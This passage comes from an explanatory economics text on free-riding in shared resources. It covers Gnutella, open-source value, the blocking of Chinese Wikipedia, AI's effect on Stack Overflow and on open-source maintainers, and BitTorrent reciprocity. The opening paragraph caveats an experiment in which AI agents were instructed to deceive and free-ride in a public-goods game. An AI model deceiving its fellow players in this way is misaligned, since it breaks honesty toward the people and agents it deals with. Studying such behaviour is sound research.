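These results do not transfer directly to people. The deceivers free-rode because they were instructed to deceive, so the experiment cannot show how many people would choose to do so or what would stop them. The agents had no money, time or reputation at stake outside the game, and all of them ran on the same fairly small model, which may behave differently from larger models and from humans. The orchard is also only partly a public good, because everyone benefits from cleaning but each harvester leaves fewer apples for the rest. A reader who falsely promises to write an encyclopedia article takes nothing from other readers, although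 she may lead them to wait for it.

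## Platform records and natural experiments

On many platforms, a small minority of users supplies most of the content. Records of who contributed what show how small that minority is. When an outside event suddenly changes who can use a platform, the same records show how the remaining contributors respond.

### File sharing on Gnutella

Gnutella, which appeared in 2000, was a file-sharing network without a central server. Each user's computer passed search requests to its neighbours and could offer files for others to download. Users got nothing in return for sharing, so each had a reason to download files without offering any.

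Adar and Huberman (2000), in *Free riding on Gnutella*, modified a Gnutella program to log the messages passing through it over 24 hours in August 2000. Some of these messages gave the number of files a computer shared. Adar and Huberman excluded about 5% of the computers because several might have reported the same address, which left 33,335. Of these, 66% shared no files. Their headline figure of almost 70% also allows for downloads that firewalls would prevent. The top 1% of computers offered 37% of all files, and the top 20% offered 98%.

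Adar and Huberman also sampled 87,668 replies to search requests to see whether people wanted the files being shared. Of the computers that shared files, 63% never replied to a search, while the top 1% sent 47% of the replies. The number of files on a computer hardly predicted how often it replied. The computer with the most replies, 3,436, shared only 695 files.

Adar and Huberman could not trace a search to the person who made it, so they did not know how much each computer downloaded. A computer that shared nothing may have belonged to a heavy downloader or to someone who tried the program only once.

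Later measurements differ on the trend. Hughes, Coulson and Walkerdine (2005), in *Free riding on Gnutella revisited*, concluded that free-riders were making the network's performance worse. Zhao, Stutzbach and Rejaie (2005), in *Characterizing Files in the Modern Gnutella Network*, found that only 15% of computers shared nothing. Their program asked each computer for a list of its files, but it reached only about 410,000 of the 2.2 million computers on the network. Most of the others had left or were behind firewalls. If none of the computers they missed shared anything, the true figure would be about 84%.

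Zhao and colleagues suggest that free-riding fell because internet connections had become faster and Gnutella's vendors encouraged their users to share. Software settings can also affect sharing. Adar and Huberman note that Napster, an earlier file-sharing service, saved downloads in a shared folder by default, so people shared them unless they took steps to avoid it. A high rate of sharing may therefore result more from a default setting than from generosity.

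### The value and authorship of open-source software

In 2024, Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou of Harvard Business School estimated what it would cost to replace widely used open-source software. Their working paper, *The Value of Open Source Software*, combines a census of open-source packages inside companies' products with a scan of about nine million company websites. According to *The $9 Trillion Value Of Open Source*, they counted the lines of code in each package and used a standard model, COCOMO II, to convert them into hours of work. They then priced those hours using wages from the 30 countries with the most GitHub users, according to heise online's *Harvard study*.

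Writing every package once would cost $4.15 billion. Hoffmann and his co-authors got their best-known figure, $8.8 trillion, by multiplying the cost of each package by the number of companies that use it. That would be the total cost if every company had to write its own copy of each package it uses.

Chad Whitacre, then at the software company Sentry, argues in *Questioning “The Value of Open Source Software”* (2024) that this scenario is unrealistic because companies would buy most of what they needed from new suppliers if free software disappeared. An appendix to the working paper gives an estimate of $177 million for such a case, in which a single firm rewrites each package and sells it. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 50,000.

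None of these figures measures the total benefit to users, which the welfare optimum depends on. The $8.8 trillion estimate assigns the same value to a package whether a company's whole business relies on it or could easily do without it. A high value also doesn't show that there is too little software. Suppose a programmer spends a week writing a date-conversion library that saves 1,000 companies a week of work each. The library saves 1,000 times as much work as it took to write, but if it already does everything its users need, another week of work on it would add nothing.

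Hoffmann and his co-authors also found that about 5% of developers (some 3,000 people) account for 93% of the $4.15 billion and 96% of the $8.8 trillion. These developers each contribute to many projects. If 3,000 people are 5%, there are about 60,000 developers in total, all of whom wrote some of the software. The total excludes people and companies that only use the software, so the figures measure inequality among contributors, not the share of users who free-ride.

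In *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026) report that only 10.32 million of the approximately 125 million repositories on GitHub, or 8%, have ever received a star. Repositories are the folders in which projects keep their code, and users give stars to projects they like or want to find again. For the programming language JavaScript, they use GHTorrent, an archive of GitHub activity, and Libraries.io, an index of software packages. Of 13.4 million JavaScript repositories, 1.28 million have a star and 840,419 are available as packages for other programmers to install. Only 392,828 projects ever appear as a dependency of another project.

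A repository without stars may hold a student's homework or a backup of somebody's notes. Few others seem to use such work, which is almost the reverse of free-riding. Koren and colleagues see the low numbers as a sign that packaging and documenting code for other people takes so much effort that only the better projects are worth it.

Koren and colleagues also estimate that, across all starred repositories, each doubling of the number of stars cuts the number of projects that reach it to slightly less than half. Among the most popular projects, each doubling cuts it to about a fifth. This faster drop means that projects with enormous numbers of stars are rarer than the overall pattern would predict. It therefore indicates weaker concentration at the top, although Koren and colleagues interpret it as stronger.

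### Concentration and harm

Harmful free-riding and an efficient division of labour can produce the same records. In the earlier ten-player example with link costs, one player does all the work both in one equilibrium and at the optimum, but the optimum requires 100 times the effort. Equal contributions don't prove efficiency either, since players can divide the work equally and still supply far too little.

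It may even be desirable for a few people to do most of the work when they are much faster than the rest. Those few may deserve some compensation, but the others' idleness doesn't reduce the total benefit.

Adar and Huberman warned that free-riding could cause networks like Gnutella to collapse. Felix Stalder disputed this in *Sharing and hoarding*, a reply in Telepolis to an early version of their study. He argued that because copying a file depletes nothing, a file-sharing network becomes more attractive whenever the variety of files grows, even if the number of users grows faster. *The Impact of Free-Riding on Peer-to-Peer Networks* similarly concludes from mathematical models that such networks can work well despite considerable free-riding.

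However, some of what Gnutella's users shared was rival. Each computer could handle only a limited number of downloads at once, so popular computers were often busy. Search requests also stopped after a fixed number of hops between computers. As more computers joined, some files fell outside the range of a given search, and newcomers who shared no files made this worse. A person who only reads an encyclopedia causes much less congestion.

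Depending on a few contributors is also risky. Adar and Huberman pointed out that the music industry would only need to sue the few Gnutella users who supplied most of the files, although users believed they were safe from copyright lawsuits because nobody could sue them all. A code library is similarly vulnerable if its only maintainer falls ill, even if it was efficient for her to do all the work until then.

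To find out whether people contribute less because others contribute, researchers need cases where the number of other contributors changes for reasons unrelated to those people's own plans.

### The block of Chinese Wikipedia

In October 2005, the Chinese government blocked access to the Chinese-language Wikipedia from mainland China. Contributors in Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore and elsewhere could still edit it but lost many of their readers and fellow editors.

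Zhang and Zhu's *Group Size and Incentives to Contribute* (2011) followed 1,707 contributors outside the block. It compared each person's weekly additions and deletions in the four weeks before 19 October with those in the four weeks after 31 October. Contributions fell by 42.8% on average.

The basic contribution game predicts that when some players leave, those who remain each contribute more. In the first worked example, ten players contribute 0.1 each, and if five leave, the remaining five contribute 0.2 each. With rising costs, the increase is smaller, from 0.46 to 0.58 each.

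The comparison is informative because the contributors outside mainland China did not choose the block. Zhang and Zhu compared each person with herself, so lasting differences in skill or free time cannot explain the result. They also adjusted for how long each person had been contributing, since people tend to contribute less over time.

The comparison still assumes that contributions would not have fallen in November anyway. To test this, Zhang and Zhu repeated the analysis for the same weeks in the two previous years. In 2004, contributions from 456 contributors rose by an estimated 1% or so, with a margin of error from a fall of about 24% to a rise of about 35%. A seasonal decline as large as the one in 2005 is therefore unlikely. The 2003 data cover only 43 contributors, too few to test for a seasonal decline.

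### Social benefits that grow with the audience

Zhang and Zhu attribute the fall to social benefits. On their account, people enjoy contributing to something that others read and work on, and this enjoyment grows with the amount they contribute and the size of the group. When the group shrinks, people get less enjoyment from each contribution.

A simple way to add this to the first worked example is to give each player a benefit of s for every unit she contributes, multiplied by the number of players n:

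uᵢ = 2√k − xᵢ + snxᵢ

The social benefit offsets part of the cost of contributing, so a unit of effort now costs the player only 1 − sn. In equilibrium this equals her marginal benefit from the shared resource:

1/√k = 1 − sn, so k = 1/(1 − sn)²

This holds as long as sn is below 1. The table shows what each player contributes before and after half of the group leaves.

| Strength of the social benefit, s | Each of ten players | Each of five players |
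|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| **0.02** | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| **0.06** | 0.63 | 0.41 |

A weak social benefit raises contributions, but people still contribute more when others leave. When the benefit is stronger, losing it as others leave outweighs the need to make up for their missing work, and each remaining person contributes about a third less.

Zhang and Zhu's 42.8% is therefore the net result of two opposing forces, and it does not show that free-riding is absent. Players who enjoy an audience work harder, but they still ignore the value of their work to everyone else. When s is 0.06, ten players supply 6.25 units, only a hundredth of the optimum, which rises to 625.

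In the basic model, a person who reads an encyclopedia without editing it has no effect on how much others write. If contributors value having readers, however, each reader gives them a reason to write more. The block cut off readers and editors at the same time, so the result does not show which group mattered more to the contributors who remained.

If the social explanation is right, contributors with closer ties to the blocked group should have cut back more. Zhang and Zhu tested this by comparing contributors who wrote in Simplified Chinese characters, the standard in mainland China, with those who wrote in Traditional characters, which are usual in Taiwan and Hong Kong. They also checked by hand whether each contributor's user page gave a real name, location, contact details and a link to a discussion page. People who reveal more about themselves probably care more about their reputation.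 Finally, they compared contributors by the share of their collaborators whom the block had cut off.

Their regression coefficients imply roughly these changes:

| Contributors | Change in contributions |
|---|---|
| **Writing in Traditional characters** | −13% |
| **Writing in Simplified characters** | −44% |
| **Revealing none of the four pieces of information** | −38% |
| **Revealing all four** | −66% |
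| **No collaborators blocked** | −14% |
| **A fifth of collaborators blocked** | −46% |

The last two rows cover only articles on uncontentious subjects, and chance could explain the 14% fall. On the same articles, contributors who had never edited user pages or their discussion pages reduced their contributions by about 16%, and those who had been more active on those pages reduced theirs more.

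These differences are hard to explain by an event that affected all contributors equally, such as a holiday. But in each comparison, the people who cut back most had contributed more to begin with. Someone who has an unusually busy month edits more articles and meets more collaborators, and is likely to do less the following month even without a block. The comparison between scripts is less open to this objection, because people seldom change the script they write in.

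### Rival explanations

Zhang and Zhu tested several other explanations for the fall in contributions. For each, they excluded the contributions or contributors that could have produced the effect and re-estimated the change. If one explanation accounted for the whole result, the fall should have disappeared.

| Possible explanation | What they removed | Remaining change |
|---|---|---|
| **Fewer disputes over contentious topics** | Articles in contentious categories | −41% |
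| **Advertisers and propagandists lost their audience** | Accounts that Wikipedia had banned | −42% |
| **Fewer new articles to revise** | Articles created after the block began | −48% |
| **Mainland editors were getting around the block** | Very heavy contributors and people who edited articles on information technology | −40% |

The fall is much the same in every row, although the last test removed more than a third of the contributors.

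The test for new articles doesn't rule out a related explanation, that editors' efforts are strategic complements. When one editor adds a section to an old article, another may correct it or add a source, so losing fellow editors leaves less to do even for someone who doesn't care about an audience. Mainland editors had worked on old articles as well as new ones, so excluding the new ones doesn't remove this effect. It would also explain why contributors with more blocked collaborators cut back more. It fits less well with the fall in additions, which was almost as large as the fall in total contributions, because people can add text without waiting for others to edit first.

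The test for mainland editors is also incomplete, because an interest in information technology is only a rough guide to who knows how to use a proxy server, which makes a user appear to be somewhere else. Some mainland editors may have reached Wikipedia this way. If Zhang and Zhu counted them as outside the block, part of the measured fall would come from the inconvenience of using a proxy. These editors would mostly write in Simplified characters, so they would widen the gap between the two scripts.

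The block may also have damaged morale. Google searches for "Chinese Wikipedia" jumped when it began, and the number of new contributors dropped sharply. Some people may have contributed less because they doubted the project had a future. Zhang and Zhu compared only the four weeks before the block with the four weeks after, so their main estimate cannot distinguish such a temporary shock from a lasting response to a smaller group.

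### Network positions after the block

The block also rearranged the network among the remaining editors. Zhang and Wang (2012), in *Network Positions and Contributions to Online Public Goods*, treat two editors as linked if they have edited the same article. They studied how changes in an editor's position after the block affected what she did next, using three measures:

- **Degree** is the number of editors to whom she has a direct link.
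- **Closeness** is higher when she can reach other editors in fewer steps.
- **Betweenness** is higher when she connects editors who would otherwise be far apart or completely separate.

Suppose Ana has worked with Ben and Chloe in Taipei and with two editors in Beijing. Ben and Chloe have also worked with each other, as have the two Beijing editors, but only Ana has worked with editors in both cities. The block then removes the Beijing editors.

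| | Direct links | Average steps to the others | Pairs who depend on her as a connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana, before** | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| **Ana, after** | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **Ben, before** | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| **Ben, after** | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Ana loses her role as a connector and half of her direct links. Ben keeps all his direct links and is now closer on average to the remaining editors.

AcaWiki's summary of the paper, on a site where volunteers summarise academic research, gives the results:

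| When this measure rose | Total edits | Work on articles the editor had created |
|---|---|---|
| **Degree** | Fell | Rose |
| **Closeness** | Fell | Fell |
| **Betweenness** | Rose | Rose |

Having more neighbours reduced an editor's total edits. This agrees with the model of identical players on a fixed network and with the laboratory groups in Utrecht, where people with more neighbours also contributed less. But work on the editor's own articles increased, so she may redirect part of her effort instead of simply withdrawing it, which a model with a single public good cannot capture.

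The result can be consistent with Zhang and Zhu's finding that people who lost a larger share of their collaborators cut back more. A lower degree alone should lead an editor to do more, but losing collaborators usually changes several measures at once. Ana's lower degree would lead her to edit more, and her lower betweenness would lead her to edit less, so her total could fall if the second effect is stronger. Ben would also edit less, because he is closer to the others than before.

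The links in this network only approximate the influence matrix. Two people who have edited the same article may have worked together for months, or one may have corrected a comma years after the other left. Editors also create the links by editing, so more active editors have more of them. The block helps because it changed the network from outside, but it did not assign positions at random. An editor in Taipei who had worked mainly with people in Beijing probably differed from her neighbours in other ways too.

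Links between articles may matter as well as links between people. Kummer, Saam and colleagues (2016), in *Centrality and Content Creation in Networks*, followed 7,635 articles on economic topics in the German Wikipedia for 153 weeks. Each additional link from another article in the category was associated with about 140 more bytes of content, or one or two sentences. A new link may bring in readers, some of whom become editors, which would fit the idea that contributions grow with the audience. But editors also have more reason to link to an article as it grows. Without an event like the block that changes the links from outside, researchers cannot tell from these data how much of the growth came from the extra readers.

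The arrival of ChatGPT was another outside event, and Koren and colleagues cite evidence that it reduced activity on Stack Overflow. However, it is a less direct test of group size because it both shrank the audience for people who wrote answers and gave people another way to get them.

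## Models and measurements of AI tools that use shared resources

A programmer with an obscure error message used to look for an answer on Stack Overflow and, if there was none, post the question there. Other people with the same problem could then read the replies. If she asks an AI chatbot instead, the answer stays in a private conversation, even when the chatbot learned it from Stack Overflow. Coding agents, which write and run programs for their users, can also choose an open-source library, install it and build on it without the user ever visiting the project or learning its name.

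AI tools do not deplete the archive or the library by using it, but they can replace visits from people, some of whom reported faults, answered other people's questions, hired the maintainer or bought her paid products. The block of Chinese Wikipedia suggests that contributors care about their audience, and some maintainers earn their living from people who read their documentation. These contributors and maintainers can have less reason to contribute even as use grows.

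### Questions on Stack Overflow

Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites for which ChatGPT was a poorer substitute. The Russian-language Stack Overflow and the Chinese site Segmentfault serve programmers in countries where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT. Mathematics Stack Exchange and MathOverflow cover university and research mathematics, which the free version of ChatGPT handled badly at the time. The researchers measured the change in weekly posts on Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and subtracted the change on the other sites, which removes the effect of holidays and other events that affected all five.

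By this measure, activity was about 25% lower after six months, and 15% lower on average over the period. Weekly posts fell from about 60,000 to 40,000, whereas they had previously been falling by about 7,000 a year. The votes posts received hardly changed, and experts and beginners cut back similarly, so the decline was not limited to the worst posts.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues regard 25% as a lower bound on ChatGPT's effect, because some people in Russia and China used ChatGPT anyway and the comparison sites may also have lost posts to it. That holds only if nothing else reduced the number of posts on Stack Overflow alone. The site's ban on AI-written content is one possibility, because moderators may have removed some of the missing posts. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) dates the ban to shortly after ChatGPT's release.

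The decline has continued. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) gives these counts of new questions from the site's public database:

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| **March 2014 (the peak)** | 207,169 |
| **November 2022** | 109,120 |
| **December 2024** | 17,915 |
| **December 2025** | 4,166 |
| **September 2026** | 969 |

ChatGPT cannot explain all of Stack Overflow's decline. Poleg points out in *Questions Humans Still Ask* that the decline began long before generative AI and that a moderators' strike disrupted the site in 2023. According to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026), annual questions had already fallen by 39% between 2016 and 2022. In one sample of 968 posts by new users, 49% were closed, got no response or were voted down without explanation. But the site had long been known as unfriendly by 2022, when it still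 received 1.3 million questions, compared with about 109,000 in 2025. Bad treatment may explain why people left so readily once they had somewhere else to ask.

How much the public archive loses depends on which questions people stop posting. Han and colleagues used an AI classifier to rate the difficulty of a sample of questions about the programming language Python. In the three years after ChatGPT's release, the share of basic questions fell from about 33% to 7%, and the share of advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. Easy questions declined mainly on topics where the archive was already large. Much of this decline is probably no loss, since another question about writing a loop adds little to an archive that already has the answer.

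The number of advanced questions can fall even as their share of all questions rises. If the Python shares held for all of Stack Overflow, advanced questions fell from about 16,000 in November 2022 to about 2,200 in December 2025. The site's head of community, quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), replies that such figures "confuse a change in how people access knowledge with the disappearance of the knowledge". The old answers remain available, but they cannot cover software that appears after people stop adding to them.

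### A model of developers who need users

Koren and colleagues model what happens when AI tools come between software packages and their users. Developers first decide whether to build a package, and those who do pay a development cost Φ before they know how good it will be. Because developers build on existing packages, Φ falls when more and better software is available. The parameter β measures the strength of this effect. If β is 1/3, a 1% increase in the value of available software lowers Φ by about a third of a percent.

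A package's quality is then random, and the chance that it exceeds x is x^(−γ), where 1 is the lowest possible quality. With γ = 3, one package in eight has a quality above 2.

Once a developer knows the quality of her package, she decides whether to share it. Sharing takes a fixed amount of work τ, such as writing documentation, and earns her a reward π per user, which can be money, reputation or a better job. The number of users is proportional to quality raised to the power σ, which measures how readily people switch between packages. With σ = 1.5, doubling the quality brings 2.8 times as many users. She shares the package only if her total reward is at least τ.

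Finally, each user chooses between using a package directly and using it through an AI tool. If the AI tool makes the package ζ times as productive, the share of users who choose it is

v = ζ^θ / (1 + ζ^θ)

where θ measures how readily people switch between the two ways of using the same package. At ζ = 1, half of them use the AI tool. With θ = 3, the share reaches 70% when ζ is about 1.33. In the main version of the model, only direct users bring any reward, so π falls in proportion to 1 − v.

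With these parameter values, the average shared package earns 2τ. Half of all rewards therefore go on the cost of sharing, and developers keep entering until the other half just covers the cost of development. Setting the number of users to 1 makes the total reward equal to π, so

packages shared = π / 2τ
packages built = π / 2Φ

### What happens when 70% of use goes through AI

Koren and colleagues distinguish a short run, in which developers have AI tools but users still visit projects directly, from a long run in which users switch as well. Their formulas give these changes for a share of 70%:

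| | Short run | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward per user** | No change | −70% |
| **Development cost** | −14% | +16% |
| **Packages built (entry)** | +16% | −74% |
| **Packages shared** | No change | −70% |
| **Average quality of shared packages** | +5% | −5% |
| **User welfare** | +5% | −36% |

In the short run, AI makes development cheaper, so developers build more packages. They share no more than before, because the total reward still covers the cost of sharing the same number of packages. The additional projects end up as code that nobody else uses. Stronger competition for users raises the quality a package needs to be worth sharing, which benefits users.

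In the long run, the total reward falls by 70%, and the number of shared packages falls with it. Entry falls slightly further because development becomes more expensive. AI makes each package easier to build on, but there are far fewer of them.

User welfare in this model is the product of average quality, the value of variety and ease of use. AI tools raise ease of use by 49%. The loss of variety alone would cut welfare by 55%, and the decline in quality would cut it by another 5%. Multiplying 1.49 by 0.45 and 0.95 gives 0.64, a net loss of 36%. Users lose overall because θ is larger than σ, meaning they switch more readily to an AI tool than to a different package. The tool then gives them only a modest gain over direct use, while each package that disappears is hard to replace.

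### The 84% requirement and revenue sharing

Cheaper development can make up for only a small loss of reward. When 70% of use goes through AI, entry drops below its original level if reward per user falls by more than about 11%.

If AI-mediated users bring in nothing, 84% of the original reward must come from sources that do not depend on how people use a package, such as grants or company licences. The other 16% then shrinks by 70%, so the total reward falls by about 11%. If all reward depends on use, each AI-mediated user must bring in at least 84% as much as a direct user.

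Maintaining entry, however, requires more reward per user than maintaining user welfare. The same equations imply that users would be no worse off than before AI tools even if reward per user fell by 45%, because they also gain from using the tools. To keep users that well off, about 35% of the reward would have to come from independent sources. At the 11% limit, user welfare would be about 44% above its original level. Koren and colleagues also show that, even without AI, developers build too few packages if they receive less than the full value of their work, so the original level is itself too low.

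Their main proposal is a "Spotify" model, in which AI companies share subscription income with maintainers according to how often the companies' tools use each package. Coding tools already identify the packages they import, so counting uses would add little work. Maintainers would then earn some income even from users who never open the documentation.

Getting AI companies to agree is harder. Well-maintained packages are a public good for these companies too, so each would prefer its competitors to pay. Counting imports would also miss code that a model reproduces from training, and a developer could inflate her count with automated requests. Even without inflation, the count measures how often tools use a package, which can differ greatly from how much its users would lose without it.

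### How well the model fits open source

Tailwind, a toolkit for styling web pages, is the standard example of lost visits. Its company gave the toolkit away and sold other products to people who found them while reading the documentation. According to NativeFirst's *Open Source Is Dying and Vibe Coding Is Holding the Pillow*, visits to the documentation fell 40% from early 2023 and revenue fell 80%, while the toolkit became more popular than ever. Tailwind's founder, Adam Wathan, turned down a request to publish a version of the documentation for AI tools.

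If revenue per visit had stayed the same, however, revenue would have fallen by only 40%. The rest of the fall suggests that AI tools also compete with what Tailwind sells, including ready-made page components that a coding agent can now write itself. In that case, restoring the visits would restore only part of the income. A single company is also weak evidence about open source in general.

Many projects do not depend on visits. *The value of open source* (Bleasel, 2026) distinguishes people who publish code to build a business, people who want to look like contributors, and people who enjoy helping other developers and expect nothing back. The first two groups respond to something like π, but the third may not. Organisations support open source mainly through their employees' working time, which need not depend on how many people read the documentation.

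The model also leaves out a developer's own need for the software, which is the central motive in the contribution game. A programmer who needs a date-conversion library will write one even if nobody else uses it, and will share it if that takes little effort. AI tools weaken this motive in a different way, since the programmer may ask an agent for a few lines that solve her own problem and never produce anything worth sharing.

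Several parameters come from other settings, including σ, which comes from a study of how the variety of video games affected demand for consoles. If σ were 2.5, and γ rose to 5 to keep the ratio that Koren and colleagues estimated from GitHub stars, user welfare would fall by about 8% instead of 36%, while shared packages would still fall by 70%. Koren and colleagues expect software packages to be harder to replace than video games, which would make the welfare loss larger.

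The 70% share is also a scenario. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of surveyed developers who use AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025. But these figures include anyone who uses them, even a programmer who asks one question and then reads the documentation herself.

*Who cleans up after the vibe coding party?* reports that Koren and colleagues have since tested the model's central premise with six coding models. Packages that the coding models often recommended gained many downloads, but not the engagement that usually sustains maintainers. This supports the claim that AI can increase a package's use without a matching increase in engagement. It does not establish whether maintainers lost income or stopped working.

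A collapse in entry should eventually show up in package registries, the public indexes from which programmers install software. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) estimates how the number of new packages changed in several registries. The estimates for the Python and Ruby registries show no common direction, so there is no sign yet of a uniform collapse. These data cannot rule out the long-run fall in the model, however, because it comes only after users have switched and developers have responded.

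### When AI adds to the shared resource

AI tools also make contributing easier. If AI halves the unit cost in the first worked example, players contribute until their marginal benefit, 1/√k, falls to 0.5, so total effort rises from 1 to 4. For ten players, the optimum rises from 100 to 400. The group still supplies a hundredth of the optimum, but if players contribute equally, each player's payoff doubles from 1.9 to 3.8.

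In *AI made open source fun again* (2026), Ben Balter describes using AI agents to maintain his 15-year-old plugin for the publishing software WordPress. He had neglected the plugin because catching up was harder than ignoring it. The agents took over the tedious work, while he read every change and made the decisions. Jorge Castro, who uses agents to run the open-source project Bluefin, is more guarded. He told Biberovic (2026), in *You will be busier by a lot*, that releasing software faster creates more work for maintainers, who still need to review changes. Both men know their projects well, so their experience may not apply to strangers who contribute code.

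There is also some evidence of useful contributions on Stack Overflow. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes Neha Sharma and a co-author's analysis of 9.3 million questions from 2018 to 2023. After ChatGPT's release, questions that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9%, or about 1,672 a month. AI may have helped people attempt more unusual projects, which raised questions it could not answer. The increase did not last, at least in absolute numbers, since by September 2026 the whole site received fewer than 1,672 new questions a month.

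### Review time and server capacity

AI tools also compete for the rival inputs behind a non-rival resource. In *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons*, Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues (2025) cite figures from the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, showing that bots that copy pages in bulk account for 65% of its most expensive traffic. At busy times, this traffic makes it harder to serve human readers.

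In software projects, the scarce resource is the time of the people who review proposed changes. Nadia Eghbal, quoted in Willison (2025), calls a contribution "extractive" when reviewing and merging it takes more work than the contribution is worth to the project's producers. Writing such a contribution once took enough effort to discourage most people. AI removes much of that effort, but maintainers still have to check whether the code works and fits the project.

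Suppose a maintainer has ten hours a week and each review takes half an hour. If she receives ten proposals, six of them useful, she accepts all six and has five hours left for her own work. If AI raises the number to 40, of which eight are useful, she cannot tell which ones are useful without reviewing them. She has time to review only 20, so on average she accepts four and does no work of her own. The project ends up with less, even though it received more useful proposals.

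A maintainer's time is a common-pool resource, like a fish stock, so an open project can suffer at the same time from too few good contributions and too many contributions overall.

Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, looked for this pressure in 294 popular GitHub projects. They collected 1.2 million pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, and 0.8 million issues, which include bug reports, from 2023 to 2025. After removing accounts marked as bots, they used the first two years to forecast each week of 2025 and compared the forecasts with what happened:

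| | Pull requests compared with forecast | Share merged compared with forecast |
|---|---|---|
| **All contributors** | +6.8% | −1.1% |
| **Recurring contributors** | +6.9% | −3.5% |
| **One-time contributors** | +5.8% | −18.2% |

Projects merged about 40% of pull requests from one-time contributors, well below the forecast of about half. But these contributors sent only about 25 of the roughly 520 additional pull requests a week, and nearly all of the increase came from recurring contributors. This does not fit the idea that strangers are flooding projects with careless code.

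Growth at a few busy projects may also account for much of the total. Weekly pull requests at Kibana, Elastic's data-display tool, rose from 364 in 2024 to 545 in 2025. That increase of 181 equals about a third of the estimated excess across all 294 projects.

The estimates come from separate forecasts and are slightly inconsistent. They show the overall merge rate falling by less than the rate in either group, which cannot happen when the mix of contributors hardly changed. On either set of figures, projects merged about 3% to 6% more pull requests than forecast. AI may therefore have increased accepted work while also wasting more of the reviewers' time.

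Afroz and colleagues did not observe who used AI and had no unaffected projects for comparison, so GitHub's general growth could explain part of the increase. As a check, they repeated the main analysis as if the change had come in January 2024. They found no false effect for pull requests, but they did find one for issues, so issue activity was already changing. There were also 8% fewer issues in 2025 than forecast, although they had expected an increase.

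The strain is clearer in the curl project, which maintains a widely used program for transferring data and paid people who reported security flaws. As AI-written reports multiplied, the share of valid reports fell from about one in six to one in 20 or 30, and the project ended the payments in January 2026. A reward for each valid report works badly when people can send guesses with almost no effort and volunteers need hours to check each one.

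Afroz and colleagues also asked 229 open-source practitioners which defences they would be likely to adopt. Of these, 73% chose stricter automated tests and 71% chose closing suspicious submissions without review. Only 34% chose spreading the work of sorting submissions among more people, which requires volunteers with time to spare. Quick rejection saves time now, but it may also turn away beginners whose first attempts are clumsy but who would have gone on to become maintainers. Bleasel reports that a growing number of maintainers go further and accept no pull requests at all, and that the scheduling service Cal.com closed its source code in April 2026.

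## Making access depend on contribution

A company that closes its source code, as Cal.com did, can charge for access. Exclusion gives people a reason to pay or contribute, but it turns away users whom the company could have served at no extra cost.

### What exclusion costs

Suppose ten users value a software manual at €1, €2 and so on up to €10, and writing it costs €20. If everyone can read it, its total value is €55 and the surplus after subtracting the cost is €35. No single user would pay the €20, so the author may charge a price:

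| Price | Buyers | Revenue | Value to buyers minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **€0** | 10 | €0 | €35 |
| **€2** | 9 | €18 | €34 |
| **€3** | 8 | €24 | €32 |
| **€5** | 6 | €30 | €25 |
| **€6** | 5 | €30 | €20 |

The lowest whole-number price that covers the cost is €3. It excludes the two users who value the manual least, which wastes the €3 of value they would have got. The payments don't reduce the surplus, because they only move money from readers to the author. An author who wants the highest revenue will charge €5 or €6, which wastes much more.

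Charging €3 for the manual loses €3 of surplus if a donor would otherwise pay for it, but creates €32 of surplus if nobody would otherwise write it. Exclusion doesn't guarantee provision. If the manual cost €31 to write, no single price would cover that, although readers value it at €55.

Exclusion also reduces the participation problem. In the earlier scheme for ten identical players, members had a reason to leave until only two remained, because outsiders kept the full benefit. If outsiders lose access, a player who leaves the group of ten gets a payoff of 1 working alone, compared with 10 as a member.

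### File sharing under a reciprocity rule

Some systems rely on contributions in kind instead of money. Most computers on Gnutella offered no files, since people could download without sharing. BitTorrent, a later file-sharing system, makes download speed depend on uploading. Cohen (2003) explains the rule in *Incentives Build Robustness in BitTorrent*. The program cuts a file into pieces, and people downloading the same file send each other the pieces they already have. By default, each computer uploads to four others at a time. Every ten seconds it reselects them, favouring those currently sending it data fastest. It also makes a trial upload to one computer regardless of what it gets in return, and picks a new one every 30 seconds. These trials help it find better partners and let newcomers, who have nothing to offer yet, get their first pieces.

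Upload capacity is rival, as on Gnutella, even though the file is not. Refusing one downloader frees capacity for another, so this kind of exclusion wastes far less than a paywall does.

The incentive to upload ends when the download finishes. Cohen reports that people often stop uploading as soon as they have the whole file. Others continue only because the program keeps uploading until they close its window. The rule also gives nobody a reason to produce a file.

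In *Do incentives build robustness in BitTorrent?*, Piatek, Isdal and colleagues tested how well the rule works against people who try to get around it. They measured the upload capacity of BitTorrent users over 48 hours in April 2006 and used the results in a model. A computer that sent a partner about 14 kilobytes per second was almost certain to get data back. Cutting the rate from 100 to 15 kilobytes per second lowered that chance by only 1%, but cutting it from 15 to 10 lowered it by roughly 40%. Fast computers were therefore sending much more than they needed to, and slow ones received more than they sent.

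Piatek and colleagues then wrote BitTyrant, a program that uploads where it gets the most in return. It offers 10% less to a partner that keeps sending data for three rounds and 20% more to one that stops. They ran it alongside an ordinary program in 114 real groups of downloaders, with the same upload limit for both. With BitTyrant, the median download was 1.72 times as fast, and a quarter of downloads finished at least twice as fast. But if everyone used such a program, average performance could fall, because slower users depend on the extra uploads from fast ones.

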